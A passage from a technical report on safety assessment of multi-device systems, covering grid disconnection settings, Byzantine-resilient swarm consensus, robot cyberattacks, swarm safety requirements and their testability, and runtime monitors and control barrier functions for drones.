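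Ozmen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, measured how strongly each device affected the sensors in a real house. Their tool found 16 violations of safety and security policies. Earlier methods found only two of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms, so nine in ten of their warnings were wrong. The comparison does not show how many violations the new tool missed, because the 16 are only those it found.

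Measuring the size of each device's effect matters because effects add up. Suppose a window opens automatically at 26 °C and the room is at 22 °C. A heater that adds 3 °C will not open the window, and neither will an oven that adds 2 °C, but the two together will. A tool that checks the window with only one other device at a time would miss this and wrongly report that the house is safe.

### What an assessor can change

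Spreading thresholds worked for solar inverters, and it could work for data centres that count dips. No one-minute period in the Virginia event contained more than four of the six dips, so a site set to disconnect after five dips in a minute would have stayed on the grid. If sites with settings of three, four, five and six dips had each made up a quarter of the 1,260 MW, half of it would have stayed connected and the rest would have disconnected in two steps of 315 MW. Equipment at the sites with higher settings would have to ride through more dips. Spreading also needs someone with the authority to assign the settings. Germany had an ordinance for this, whereas each data centre in Virginia chose its own settings and many chose the same ones.

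Reconnection needs the same care. A fixed delay of 30 seconds stops one device from switching repeatedly, but a million devices with the same delay will return together. Random delays prevent this if they are long enough. Suppose the 100,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts from the earlier example each have to run for half an hour after a power cut. If they restart at random times over ten minutes, their total demand still reaches 200 MW, though more gradually, but if they restart over two hours, about a quarter run at any moment and the total stays near 50 MW. For large sites, NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance on how fast demand may return.

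A German inverter that disconnected at exactly 50.2 Hz passed its test, but it was dangerous for so many inverters to disconnect at the same frequency. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* argues for testing the system as well as its components. DNV sells such tests, but the history of the inverters supports its argument. An assessor can simulate a population of devices using each device's settings, apply a recorded disturbance such as the six dips in Virginia, and compare how much disconnects with what the grid can withstand. For continental Europe, ENTSO-E set that limit at 4,500 MW of generation disconnecting at 50.2 Hz, of which Germany's share was 3,161 MW.

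Missing settings are the main difficulty. According to Savalia, when a data centre's settings are in doubt, planners at the Texas grid operator assume the worst and model it as disconnecting whenever the voltage drops below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and not reconnecting. Data centres whose owners document a better response are modelled accordingly, which gives owners a reason to supply the data. In Germany, some settings were still unknown when the repair programme ended, after visits to about half a million plants. Döring and colleagues estimated that between 2,650 and 3,350 MW might still disconnect at 50.2 Hz. The limit falls within that range, so nobody could be sure that Germany had met it.

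## Hostile and compromised members

The failures described so far were accidental. An attacker who takes over part of a group can choose which devices fail, when and how, so an assessor can no longer estimate the risk by multiplying small probabilities together. A stalled e-puck trapped the robots that happened to be near it, but an attacker could stall one where it would trap the most robots.

In a fleet or a scripted show, the obvious target is the central computer, because whoever controls it controls every device. A swarm has no central computer to attack, but any member can mislead its neighbours. A member that sends false or inconsistent information, through malice or malfunction, is called Byzantine. If it broadcasts by radio or light, all its neighbours receive the same false value, but if it has a separate connection to each neighbour, it can send each one something different, which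 is harder to defend against.

### One member that never changes its value

Under the averaging rule described earlier, a member that ignores the others and keeps sending the same value pulls them all towards that value. For example, the line of four robots with speeds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres a second normally settles at 25. If the fastest robot reports 40 in every round, the other three approach 40 instead.

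The change is hard to spot. After two rounds, the robot next to the Byzantine one has a speed of 30 instead of 29.4, and the other two have exactly the speeds they would have had anyway. The farthest robot takes 66 rounds to come within 1 of the false value. The averaging rule would lead the others towards even an implausible value, such as 400, if the Byzantine robot reported it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) warn in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that this could be dangerous in physical systems.

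### Discarding extreme values

Their remedy is a trimming rule called Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that a device must be able to tolerate. In every round, each device then does the following:

- It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
- Of the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
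- Of the values below its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
- It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

If F is 1 and a device at 11 receives 10, 12, 13 and 100, it discards 10 and 100 and moves to 12, the average of 11, 12 and 13. Averaging all five values would have moved it to 29.2.

The device does not need to know which neighbours are Byzantine. If it keeps a false value above its own, it must have discarded F values that were at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from other Byzantine neighbours, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. The same reasoning applies to values below its own. The device therefore keeps a false value only if it lies within the range of honest values, so honest devices never leave the range in which they started.

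LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes and compromised the one with the most links. Under plain averaging, the compromised node drove the others' values outside their starting range and prevented agreement. Under W-MSR, the others agreed, even when about half of the links dropped out in nine of every ten steps.

Under W-MSR, an attacker can still choose any outcome within the range of the honest members' starting values. The starting values in the simulation lay between 0 and 1, and the compromised node could have steered the group to any value between them. If honest robots start with speeds from 10 to 40, a Byzantine member may be able to hold them all at 40. An assessor who relies on W-MSR therefore has to show that every value in the range is safe, not just the average.

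### The price in links

Trimming keeps values in range on any network, but it can prevent agreement. In the line of four robots, with F set to 1, every robot would discard everything it received, so no speed would change.

Dense networks can also fail to reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight nodes in two groups of four, where each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to two nodes in the other. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing five nodes. But if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and F is set to 2, each node discards both values from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even though no member is Byzantine.

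Agreement depends on whether enough outside information reaches a single device directly. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of devices within it, at least one group contains a device with r or more neighbours outside its own group. W-MSR guarantees agreement on a (2F + 1)-robust network as long as no honest device has more than F Byzantine neighbours. If the two groups hold the highest and lowest values, some device has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. It discards at most F of their values, so at least one of the remaining values comes from an honest neighbour and draws the device towards the others.

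In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) proved that an r-robust network needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. The smallest such network has 2r − 1 devices.

| Byzantine neighbours tolerated (F) | Robustness needed (r) | Fewest devices | Fewest links | Links needed just to connect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 165 | 20 |
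| 10 | 21 | 41 | 630 | 40 |

The network in the bottom row has more than three-quarters of all possible links among its 41 devices. Methods that give each device more information about the whole network need fewer links. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger condition on the network as a trade-off for a rule that is easy to compute.

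Robustness is also difficult to check, because no known method does it efficiently for large networks and the links in a swarm change as the robots move. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) offers a much simpler test, in which each robot only counts its neighbours. Agreement is guaranteed with up to F Byzantine robots if every robot's neighbours always number at least F plus half the size of the swarm. By this test, each robot in a swarm of 100 would need 55 neighbours to tolerate five Byzantine robots, about five times the theoretical minimum.

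Robots with short-range radios would have to crowd together to meet that condition, which would keep a swarm from spreading out to search a wide area. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that relaying messages through other robots reduces the number of links needed, although relayed values can arrive at different times.

### Making false reports expensive

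W-MSR has no memory, so a robot that has sent a hundred false values has as much influence in the next round as any other. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested a swarm that keeps a record on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared log made of blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Every robot stores a copy of the log and runs the same program, called a smart contract, on it.

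In the experiments, up to 24 small wheeled robots wandered over black and white tiles in an arena 1.9 metres square. They had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Sending a report cost 40 tokens. Once the contract had as many reports as there were robots, it rejected those more than 20 percentage points from the current estimate and averaged the rest into a new one. Robots with accepted reports got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the others lost. For example, if the contract rejected 3 reports out of 16, the other 13 robots each received a bonus of about 9.2 tokens from the 120 lost.

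All robots also received a basic income of 20 tokens when the blockchain reached 1, 2, 4, 8 blocks and so on. This gave them enough to start with, but the payments soon became rare. Even with a new block every 15 seconds, the fastest rate allowed, the income would pay for only about six reports in ten hours, so a robot whose reports the contract keeps rejecting loses nearly all its influence.

With 9 of the 24 robots always reporting 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of nine zeros and fifteen accurate reports would be off by 9.4 points. In simulations of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. There is less evidence from real robots, with five runs for each setting, but it closely matched the simulations.

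The computing load was manageable. In a test with eight real robots, average processor use rose from about 5% to 31%, and memory use from 25% to at most 41%. For 120 simulated robots, ten hours of records took up 74 megabytes. Delay is a more serious limitation. A robot moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 4.5 metres in the 15 seconds between blocks, so a swarm cannot use the blockchain to avoid collisions. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to the individual robots.

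### When the majority is wrong

An attacker who controls more than half of the robots can decide what goes into the record. Fewer robots may be enough if the swarm splits into groups that lose contact with each other.

A majority can also be wrong without an attacker. Suppose 21 of the 24 robots have ground sensors from a bad batch and report 0% white tiles, while the other three correctly report 25%. The first estimate would be about 3%, which is 22 points below the correct reports, so the contract would reject those reports and take the three robots' tokens. W-MSR has the same weakness, because it keeps values within the range of the honest reports even if all of those are wrong. Neither method protects against common-cause failure, and the token system makes it worse by stopping the correct robots from reporting.

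Honest robots can also lose influence through bad luck. In one simulation, two of them sent inaccurate reports early on, before they had seen enough of the floor. The contract rejected the reports, and both robots earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of the run.

### Swarms that robots can join

The 2023 experiments used a fixed group of robots. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues studied open swarms, in which robots join and leave during the task, in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026). When they started a swarm with half its members Byzantine and then added only honest robots, the earlier method failed. The Byzantine robots had already driven the estimate towards zero, so the contract rejected accurate reports from the newcomers. Byzantine robots could also escape rejection by keeping their reports just inside the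 limit. Each accepted report lowered the estimate, so the next one could be even lower.

Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots vote to remove one another. Each voter lists the robots it suspects and can keep its method for choosing them private. The contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. A new robot cannot vote until it has sent a set number of valid reports, which was 1 or 10 in the experiments.

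The hardest test began with 12 honest simulated robots and admitted only Byzantine newcomers. Two joined at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined each time the swarm removed a robot. The Byzantine share of the swarm rose as high as 80% under the ten-report rule and 100% under the one-report rule. No robots joined in the last 15 minutes of each one-hour run. The Byzantine share then fell below a third under the ten-report rule but stayed high under the one-report rule, because newcomers had gained votes early and used them to remove honest robots.

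A swarm that was 80% Byzantine could recover because most of the Byzantine robots had no vote. A safety case for such a swarm should therefore track who controls most of the votes as well as who controls most of the robots. Recovery was easier because no newcomers arrived for 15 minutes, and a real attacker might not allow such a pause. A patient attacker could also send ten honest reports before starting to cheat. Zakir and colleagues suggest that voters could counter this by judging a robot's whole history.

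The swarms also expelled honest robots, partly because voters treated three or more nearly identical reports as a sign of collusion, and honest reports also become nearly identical as the robots approach the right answer. Four demonstrations with real robots, one for each combination of voting rule and type of Byzantine behaviour, roughly matched the simulations. In the main simulations, voters looked for suspects about every eight minutes, which is far too slow to stop a robot driving towards someone.

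### Infection from robot to robot

All these defences require a limit on how many members an attacker can control. That limit is hard to justify when every robot runs the same software. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface that several Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. It gave an attacker within radio range complete control. An infected robot could then find and take over other Unitree robots nearby without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and the vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), describes them as sharing firmware.

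The disclosure showed that infection could spread but gave no evidence that it had. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots. A year later, Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) reported another attack of this kind.

If every robot in a swarm is the same vulnerable model, F could be as large as the swarm. Buying from several makers helps only if their software is unrelated and no maker supplies too large a share. If two makers each supplied half the robots, a flaw in one maker's robots would leave no honest majority. With three equal suppliers, a robot with 12 neighbours would have about four from the compromised maker, and sometimes more. F would then have to be at least 4, which requires a 9-robust network with at least 108 links.

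Operators can also make infection harder. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, argues that robots should authenticate every contact and discount data from a compromised member before the harm spreads. Authentication works best when each robot has its own secret key. TechRadar lists keys built into the software among the Unitree weaknesses, and if many robots share such a key, an attacker who extracts it from one can use it against the rest. Even with separate keys, authentication establishes only who sent a message. A compromised robot can still use its valid key to send false data, so the swarm also needs trimming or voting.

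### Attacks on energy devices

On 29 December 2025, coordinated cyberattacks in Poland hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacks disrupted communications at the energy sites, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*.

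Many turbines or panels can depend on the same few pieces of equipment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, explains that a wind or solar farm sends all its power through one substation, where the grid operator oversees the connection. An attacker who reaches the substation does not need to compromise each turbine. A farm that loses its communications but keeps generating still affects the grid's voltage and frequency, even though the operator may be unable to monitor or control it.

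CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant. The attack involved a private mobile data network, a route investigators had not seen before. Assessors should therefore not assume that a network is safe because it is private. CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

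An attacker who controlled enough household devices could disturb the grid by suddenly changing demand. The 100,000 heaters in the earlier example started together on a cheap tariff by accident, but an attacker could cause the same jump deliberately and choose the worst moment for it. By a rough calculation, switching on 1.5 million 2 kW heaters at once would raise demand by 3 GW, enough to use up the European grid's reserves. If a quarter of all heaters were already running, the attacker would need to control about 2 million.

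A company whose servers can switch millions of heaters could raise demand by 3 GW at once, and so could anyone who broke into those servers. Random delays, which stop heaters from restarting together after a power cut, would also weaken such an attack. With delays of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 5 MW a second, giving operators time to respond. The delay has to be built into the heater, where remote commands cannot change it, because an attacker who controlled the company's servers could switch off any delay the servers applied.

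## Writing safety requirements for the whole and for each device

Requiring each heater to have a built-in random delay helps meet a requirement on the whole grid, that demand must not rise faster than operators can respond. Anyone who specifies a group of machines has to write requirements at both levels. According to *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), engineers can specify a single swarm robot in the conventional way, but how to specify the behaviour of the whole swarm was still an open problem at the time.

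### From a hazard to a number

A requirement helps an assessor only if someone can test whether the system meets it. "The car must not miss stop signs" is too vague to test. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, turn it into a measurable requirement for the software that finds signs in a car's camera images. They first set an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that by the number of stop signs on such a journey gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera takes many images of each sign, and the car's braking distance determines how early the software has to find it. In their example, the software must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.

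A requirement can include a number and still be ambiguous. Software could score 95% if it missed every sign in a few scattered images, or if it failed to detect one sign in 20 in any image. The requirement therefore has to state that the 95% applies to each sign separately.

Paterson and colleagues can assign the number to a component, but in a swarm, no component has the function of keeping the exits clear.

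### What AERoS changes

The stop-sign example illustrates AMLAS, the guidance that Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted for swarms in AERoS. AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before deployment. AERoS keeps the six stages of AMLAS but replaces the trained component with the emergent behaviour of the group.

In the scoping stage of AERoS, the team describes what each robot can sense, what it can learn from its neighbours, and which settings an operator controls. The requirements stage is broader than that of AMLAS, which calls for at least performance and robustness requirements. AERoS sets requirements for performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. The first three need separate limits for faultless, degraded and worst-case operation.

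The data stage changes most from AMLAS to AERoS. Balanced data in AMLAS means enough examples of each kind of object, whereas in AERoS it means enough trials of each fault in each environment. The team also limits the information available to each robot. A cloakroom robot, for example, can store only 2 gigabytes and exchange data only within 5 metres. Without such limits, a designer could meet a requirement in simulation by using information that no real robot would have.

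In the design stage, which replaces the model-training stage of AMLAS, engineers write each robot's rules by hand or find them by automated search. They then use a suitable method to verify that the robots meet each requirement, and test the robots in realistic settings with a way to shut them all down.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had not yet taken an example through the whole AERoS process. AERoS also doesn't cover robots that learn individually, and they suggest adding AMLAS for those.

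### The cloakroom requirements

For the cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues derived example limits from the hazards, the available measurements and what the robots can realistically do. Three of the measurements have limits for each condition:

| Condition | High-impact collisions | Robots standing still outside the delivery site | Times robots come within 2 m of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | Fewer than 1 a day | Fewer than 10% | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 s |
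| Radio dead in 10% of robots, or half the wheel motors dead in 50% | Less than 0.1% more | Less than 10% more | Less than 10% more |
| Worst case | Fewer than 2 a day | Fewer than 20% | Fewer than 20 in 1,000 s |

A collision counts as high-impact above 0.5 metres a second, and a robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. The bottom row is presumably the worst case, although the original list does not label it that way, because the 20% limit would otherwise be redundant. A single limit for all conditions would have to be loose enough for the worst conditions, so it would also let a healthy swarm perform as badly as a damaged one.

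Other limits apply to each robot. It must stay below 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of an attendee, and below 0.5 metres a second within 2 metres of a trained worker. It must weigh less than 3 kilograms, carry less than 2 kilograms, and move at least every 100 seconds when outside the delivery site.

The 10% limit allows no robots to stand still in a swarm of five, but it allows 49 to do so in a swarm of 500, which is enough to block several exits. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a separate rule for the fire exit. No robot may enter a zone in front of the door, and at most one may be in a 50-centimetre margin around it.

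### What one robot can check

A robot can check some of these requirements alone, while others need information about its neighbours or the whole swarm.

| Requirement | What one robot can establish | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Move at least every 100 s | Whether it complies | Knowledge of where the delivery site is |
| Under 0.25 m/s within 3 m of an attendee | Its own speed | Detection of people, and a way to tell attendees from staff |
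| At most one robot in the exit margin | Whether it is there itself | Messages from nearby robots |
| Fewer than 10% standing still | Whether it is standing still | A count of the whole swarm |
| Fewer than one high-impact collision a day | The impacts it has felt | A total that counts each collision between two robots once |

Even the speed limit depends on sensing range and braking as well as on measuring speed. The laboratory robots can drive at 2 metres a second, and their proximity sensors reach 3 metres. Suppose a robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while an attendee walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second. Slowing to 0.25 metres a second takes about 0.64 seconds, during which the robot and the attendee each cover about 0.9 metres. To slow down by the time they are 3 metres apart, the robot would have to detect the attendee 4.8 metres away,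 so it needs a lower top speed or better sensing.

One requirement on the cloakroom list would partly solve this problem by allowing the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are. Those devices would have to work at almost the full 5-metre range, and the robots would not detect a guest who left one in a coat pocket. This is the only requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not validate in their simulator.

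Neighbouring robots should be responsible for keeping apart from each other. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors, which checked their separation without a central computer. Each drone calculated and broadcast a box containing every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds. A drone that received a box overlapping its own took avoiding action. The drones avoided all collisions in six flights, which are too few to establish a low collision rate.

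Each check took about half a second, of which the radio broadcast took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Two drones flying towards each other at 3 metres a second each would get 3 metres closer in half a second, so a separation requirement has to allow for the radio delay. Checks between pairs can also miss a problem in the group. For example, every pair of robots in a doorway may be safely apart while the group blocks the doorway.

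Only an observer of the whole group can check the total number of collisions and the share of robots standing still. In a fleet, the central coordinator can do this, but a swarm needs something extra, such as overhead cameras. For household heaters on a grid, there may be no such observer. *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (Hauert, 2026) argues for swarms that share information globally as well as locally. This would let robots check more of the group requirements themselves, but it could also make them depend on a communication service that can fail for all of them at once.

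### A limit nobody can test

A safety requirement for the whole swarm could limit the rise in high-impact collisions to less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose their radios. If the swarm normally has one such collision a day, this allows fewer than one extra collision in 1,000 days. To test this, engineers would run the swarm for equal periods with and without the faults and compare the number of collisions.

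The counts would differ by chance anyway. Rare events often follow a Poisson distribution, as Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing of Poisson Rates*, explain. A count that averages N then typically varies by about √N, and the difference between two such counts by about √(2N). The faults add only 0.001 × N collisions. If the test may give a false alarm 5% of the time, the difference has to exceed 1.645 × √(2N) to count as a rise. The expected rise reaches that threshold when

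0.001 × N = 1.645 × √(2N), so N ≈ 5.4 million

Each half of the comparison therefore needs about 5.4 million collisions, which would take almost 15,000 years at one a day. Even then, the test would detect a true rise of 0.1% only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 12.4 million collisions in each half, or 34,000 years. A swarm that collides only once in ten days would need ten times as long, so the requirement is harder to test for safer swarms. Detecting a doubling from one collision a day to two takes only 17 to 20 days for each half, according to the sample sizes in *SSiz2Counts Tab*.

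Simulation could shorten the wait. A thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would simulate 15,000 years in about two months. But the result would describe simulated robots, and real ones may behave differently. In the fire-exit tests by Abeywickrama and colleagues, real robots spent almost 60% longer in the forbidden zone than robots in the more realistic of two simulators, so a simulated difference of 0.1% would be weak evidence about real collisions.

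A requirement for a very low failure rate can still be useful if engineers can calculate that rate from tests of individual parts. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* sets a target of less than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence through flight testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a crash. The framework instead gives each drone two navigation channels that each fail about once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

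That calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently. If just 1% of the failures affected both channels, the drone would lose navigation about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. The target must also state whether it applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. If it applies to each drone, a swarm of 500 could have a crash every 20,000 hours of swarm operation and still just meet the target.

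### Limits that do the same job

The cloakroom list sets a more practical limit of fewer than two high-impact collisions a day for faulty operation. If engineers treat this as an average, a day and a half without such a collision gives 95% confidence that the swarm meets it, because a swarm that averaged two a day would go that long without one only 5% of the time. For faultless operation, where the limit is one a day, the same confidence takes three days without a collision. The trial has to resemble real use, with the same number of robots and people.

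A requirement can limit robots' speed to prevent severe collisions between them, instead of setting a permitted number. If the 0.5 metres a second threshold for a high-impact collision refers to the speed at which two robots approach each other, robots that never exceed 0.25 metres a second cannot have such a collision, however many radios fail. An inspector can test the speed cap on each robot in minutes. The cap does not prevent a person from walking into a robot at 1.4 metres a second.

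A limit on kinetic energy accounts for mass as well as speed. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. At the weight limits, a loaded robot has a mass of 5 kilograms. Its kinetic energy is 10 joules at 2 metres a second, about 0.6 joules at 0.5 metres a second, and less than 0.2 joules at 0.25 metres a second.

The cloakroom list limits the robot's weight and acceleration to reduce the force of a collision, but force also depends on speed and on how far the surfaces give. If 0.6 joules is absorbed over 5 millimetres, the average force is about 120 newtons. Padding that gives by 2 centimetres reduces it to 30 newtons, so a padding requirement would be worth adding.

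Separation limits reduce the number of collisions as well as their severity. Each robot needs enough room to react and brake, plus the distance both robots cover while messages are in transit. All these limits slow the robots down. Crossing a 50-metre hall takes 25 seconds at 2 metres a second but 200 seconds at 0.25, which is a reason to apply the lowest speed only near people and other robots. The operator should still count real collisions, since a speed cap can fail or the calculation behind it may be wrong.

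### Ten questions for finding gaps

A list of precise limits can still omit a whole kind of hazard. Hunt and Hauert proposed ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before deploying a swarm. In paraphrase:

1. Is it ethical to use a swarm for this purpose?
2. Does the swarm comply with the laws that apply where it will operate?
3. Could investigators find out why it failed?
4. Can its users step in to prevent unwanted behaviour?
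5. Could a single robot physically harm people, animals or the environment?
6. Could the group do so through its emergent behaviour?
7. Could the way a single robot behaves make the operation unsafe?
8. Could a failure of the group's behaviour do so?
9. Could an attacker hack a single robot?
10. Could an attacker subvert the behaviour of the group?

They applied the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. One robot is too small to damage a boat, but the whole swarm could if it gathered in one place. The robots could also cause harm by failing to report pollution.

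The published examples of cloakroom requirements cover physical harm in detail but include nothing about hacking or recording data for an investigation. The ten questions reveal those gaps, but they don't set thresholds or specify who decides whether an answer is satisfactory.

Later work deals with some of this. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025), Winfield, Swana and colleagues assign seven of the questions to the swarm as a whole and three (5, 7 and 9) to individual robots. They add an ethical risk assessment based on the British standard BS 8611, which the team carries out on the requirements and reviews after testing. They also call for data logs, independent accident investigations and a governance board that includes people affected by the swarm. The board could order changes to the operation and would watch it closely until unexpected behaviour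 became rare enough. The review *Trustworthy swarms* (2023) covers how to specify and verify swarms, and how people monitor and control them.

### When safe robots get in the way

Hunt and Hauert warn that warehouse robots could block exit routes. The three robots in the earlier example blocked a doorway by obeying the rule to stop near people. The 100-second limit on standing still would take effect too late. If one person a second normally gets through the doorway (an invented rate), 100 people could be waiting before the first robot had to move.

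A better requirement depends on where the robot is. In open space, it stops when someone comes close. In an exit margin, it leaves slowly by a route away from the crowd, and stops only if moving would make it touch someone. To follow this rule, the robot has to know where the exit is. The cloakroom robots broke the fire-exit rule in simulation and in the laboratory, and Abeywickrama and colleagues suggested marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon and designing the robots to avoid it. A robot with dead motors cannot leave, so it matters that the robot is light enough for a person to push aside.

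Limits can also make the task impossible. If every handover brings a robot within 2 metres of a guest, the faultless limit allows only nine handovers in 1,000 seconds. Returning coats to 50 guests would take about an hour and a half, and 1,000 guests would take 31 hours. Operators under pressure would probably ignore such a limit. The robots could instead leave the coats at a counter and withdraw before the guests approach, or the limit could exclude slow, planned handovers and count only unexpected encounters.

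The cloakroom list also allows at most four robots to request help from a trained worker at once. This protects the worker from overload, but a fifth robot may need help just as much, like the robotaxis that waited in San Francisco's traffic, so the requirements should specify where it waits. They should also set priorities for when two limits conflict, such as avoiding contact with people first, keeping exits clear second and delivering coats last. Engineers can test these priorities by sending a crowd towards an exit while several robots are in the margin and one of them has a dead motor.

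## Limits and fallbacks that each device enforces

A robot must enforce its speed limit near guests even when its planning software chooses a higher speed. Runtime assurance is a standard way to do this. A planner too complex to verify fully proposes each action, and a simple, verified monitor checks it against a safety limit. If the limit is near, a switching rule transfers control to a verified fallback, such as braking or landing.

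The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. At 2 metres a second, the cloakroom robot in the earlier braking example needs 0.9 metres to stop, so a monitor that switches half a metre from a wall switches too late to prevent a collision.

### A monitor on every drone

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* describes search-and-rescue drones that each carry such a monitor, on separate hardware from the computer that runs the swarm software. The monitor enforces three rules:

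- If a motor's speed differs too much from the commanded speed, or the battery voltage is low, the monitor marks propulsion as degraded and caps the drone's speed.
- If satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, it marks navigation as failed and the drone lands.
- If messages from the other drones stop or the signal is too weak, it marks communication as failed and the drone returns to base.

These three entries make up the drone's health state, which the other drones use to divide the work. In the framework's main example, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects this within 50 milliseconds, and by 100 milliseconds it has capped the drone's speed and switched the flight controller to a mode for a damaged motor. By 200 milliseconds the swarm software has broadcast the new health state, and by 500 neighbouring drones have taken over the damaged drone's search area. The damaged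 drone becomes a radio relay.

The drones divide tasks by bidding, and the lowest bid wins. A bid is the weighted distance to the task plus a penalty for poor health. Suppose a damaged drone is 100 metres from a task and a healthy one is 400 metres away. If the task needs agile flying, the damaged drone's penalty is infinite, so it cannot win. If the task is to relay messages and the penalty is 200, the damaged drone wins with a bid of 300 against the healthy drone's 400.

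The monitor passes the drone's health state to the swarm software, which sends it to the other drones by radio. The framework treats this software as untrusted. If the software crashes, the monitor detects the crash and puts the drone into a safe state. But a check for crashes will not catch software that keeps running and broadcasts an old or altered health state. The framework requires authenticated encryption on each link, but that does not protect data inside the software between two links. If the monitor signed and time-stamped each health state, neighbouring drones could detect old or altered ones.

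The evaluation traced each hazard to a safeguard, modelled reliability and walked through the motor fault, all on paper, so the times above are design targets, not measurements. The 100-millisecond target may be too slow. The framework includes a formula for how long a drone has before it tilts beyond recovery, which gives 93 milliseconds using the example figures for a 10-kilogram drone with the worst thrust imbalance.

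The reliability model assumes that the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor catches a share C of those failures. The monitor's own undetected faults add one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To stay below one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours, the drone therefore needs

0.0001 × (1 − C) + 0.00000001 < 0.0000001, so C > 0.9991

A monitor that caught 99% of failures would allow about ten times too many crashes. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches 99.91%, engineers would have to inject about 3,300 representative faults, and the monitor would have to catch them all. The model also treats failures of the monitor and the mission computer as independent, although a fault in a shared power supply or clock could disable both.

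None of the three rules limits how close drones may come to each other. The framework leaves separation mainly to the swarm planner and a collision-avoidance system, both on the less trusted side of the design. A verified monitor could take over this job if the separation rule were simple enough.

### A rule that keeps two drones apart

Control barrier functions provide such rules. A barrier function is a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. For two robots at distance d that must stay at least D apart, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, use

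h = d² − D²

and require that h never fall faster than a constant γ times its own value:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

As the robots approach each other, h shrinks, and so does the maximum rate at which it may shrink. Suppose two drones are 5 metres apart, the minimum distance is 2 metres and γ is 1 per second. Then h starts at 21, must be at least 7.7 after one second and 1.05 after three, and never reaches zero.

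The condition translates into a speed limit. If the drones close at speed v, d² falls at a rate of 2dv, so 2dv can be at most γ(d² − D²). Dividing by 2d gives

v ≤ γ(d² − D²) / 2d

| Distance apart | Permitted closing speed | Each drone's half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.1 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.83 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 2.2 m | 0.19 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 |

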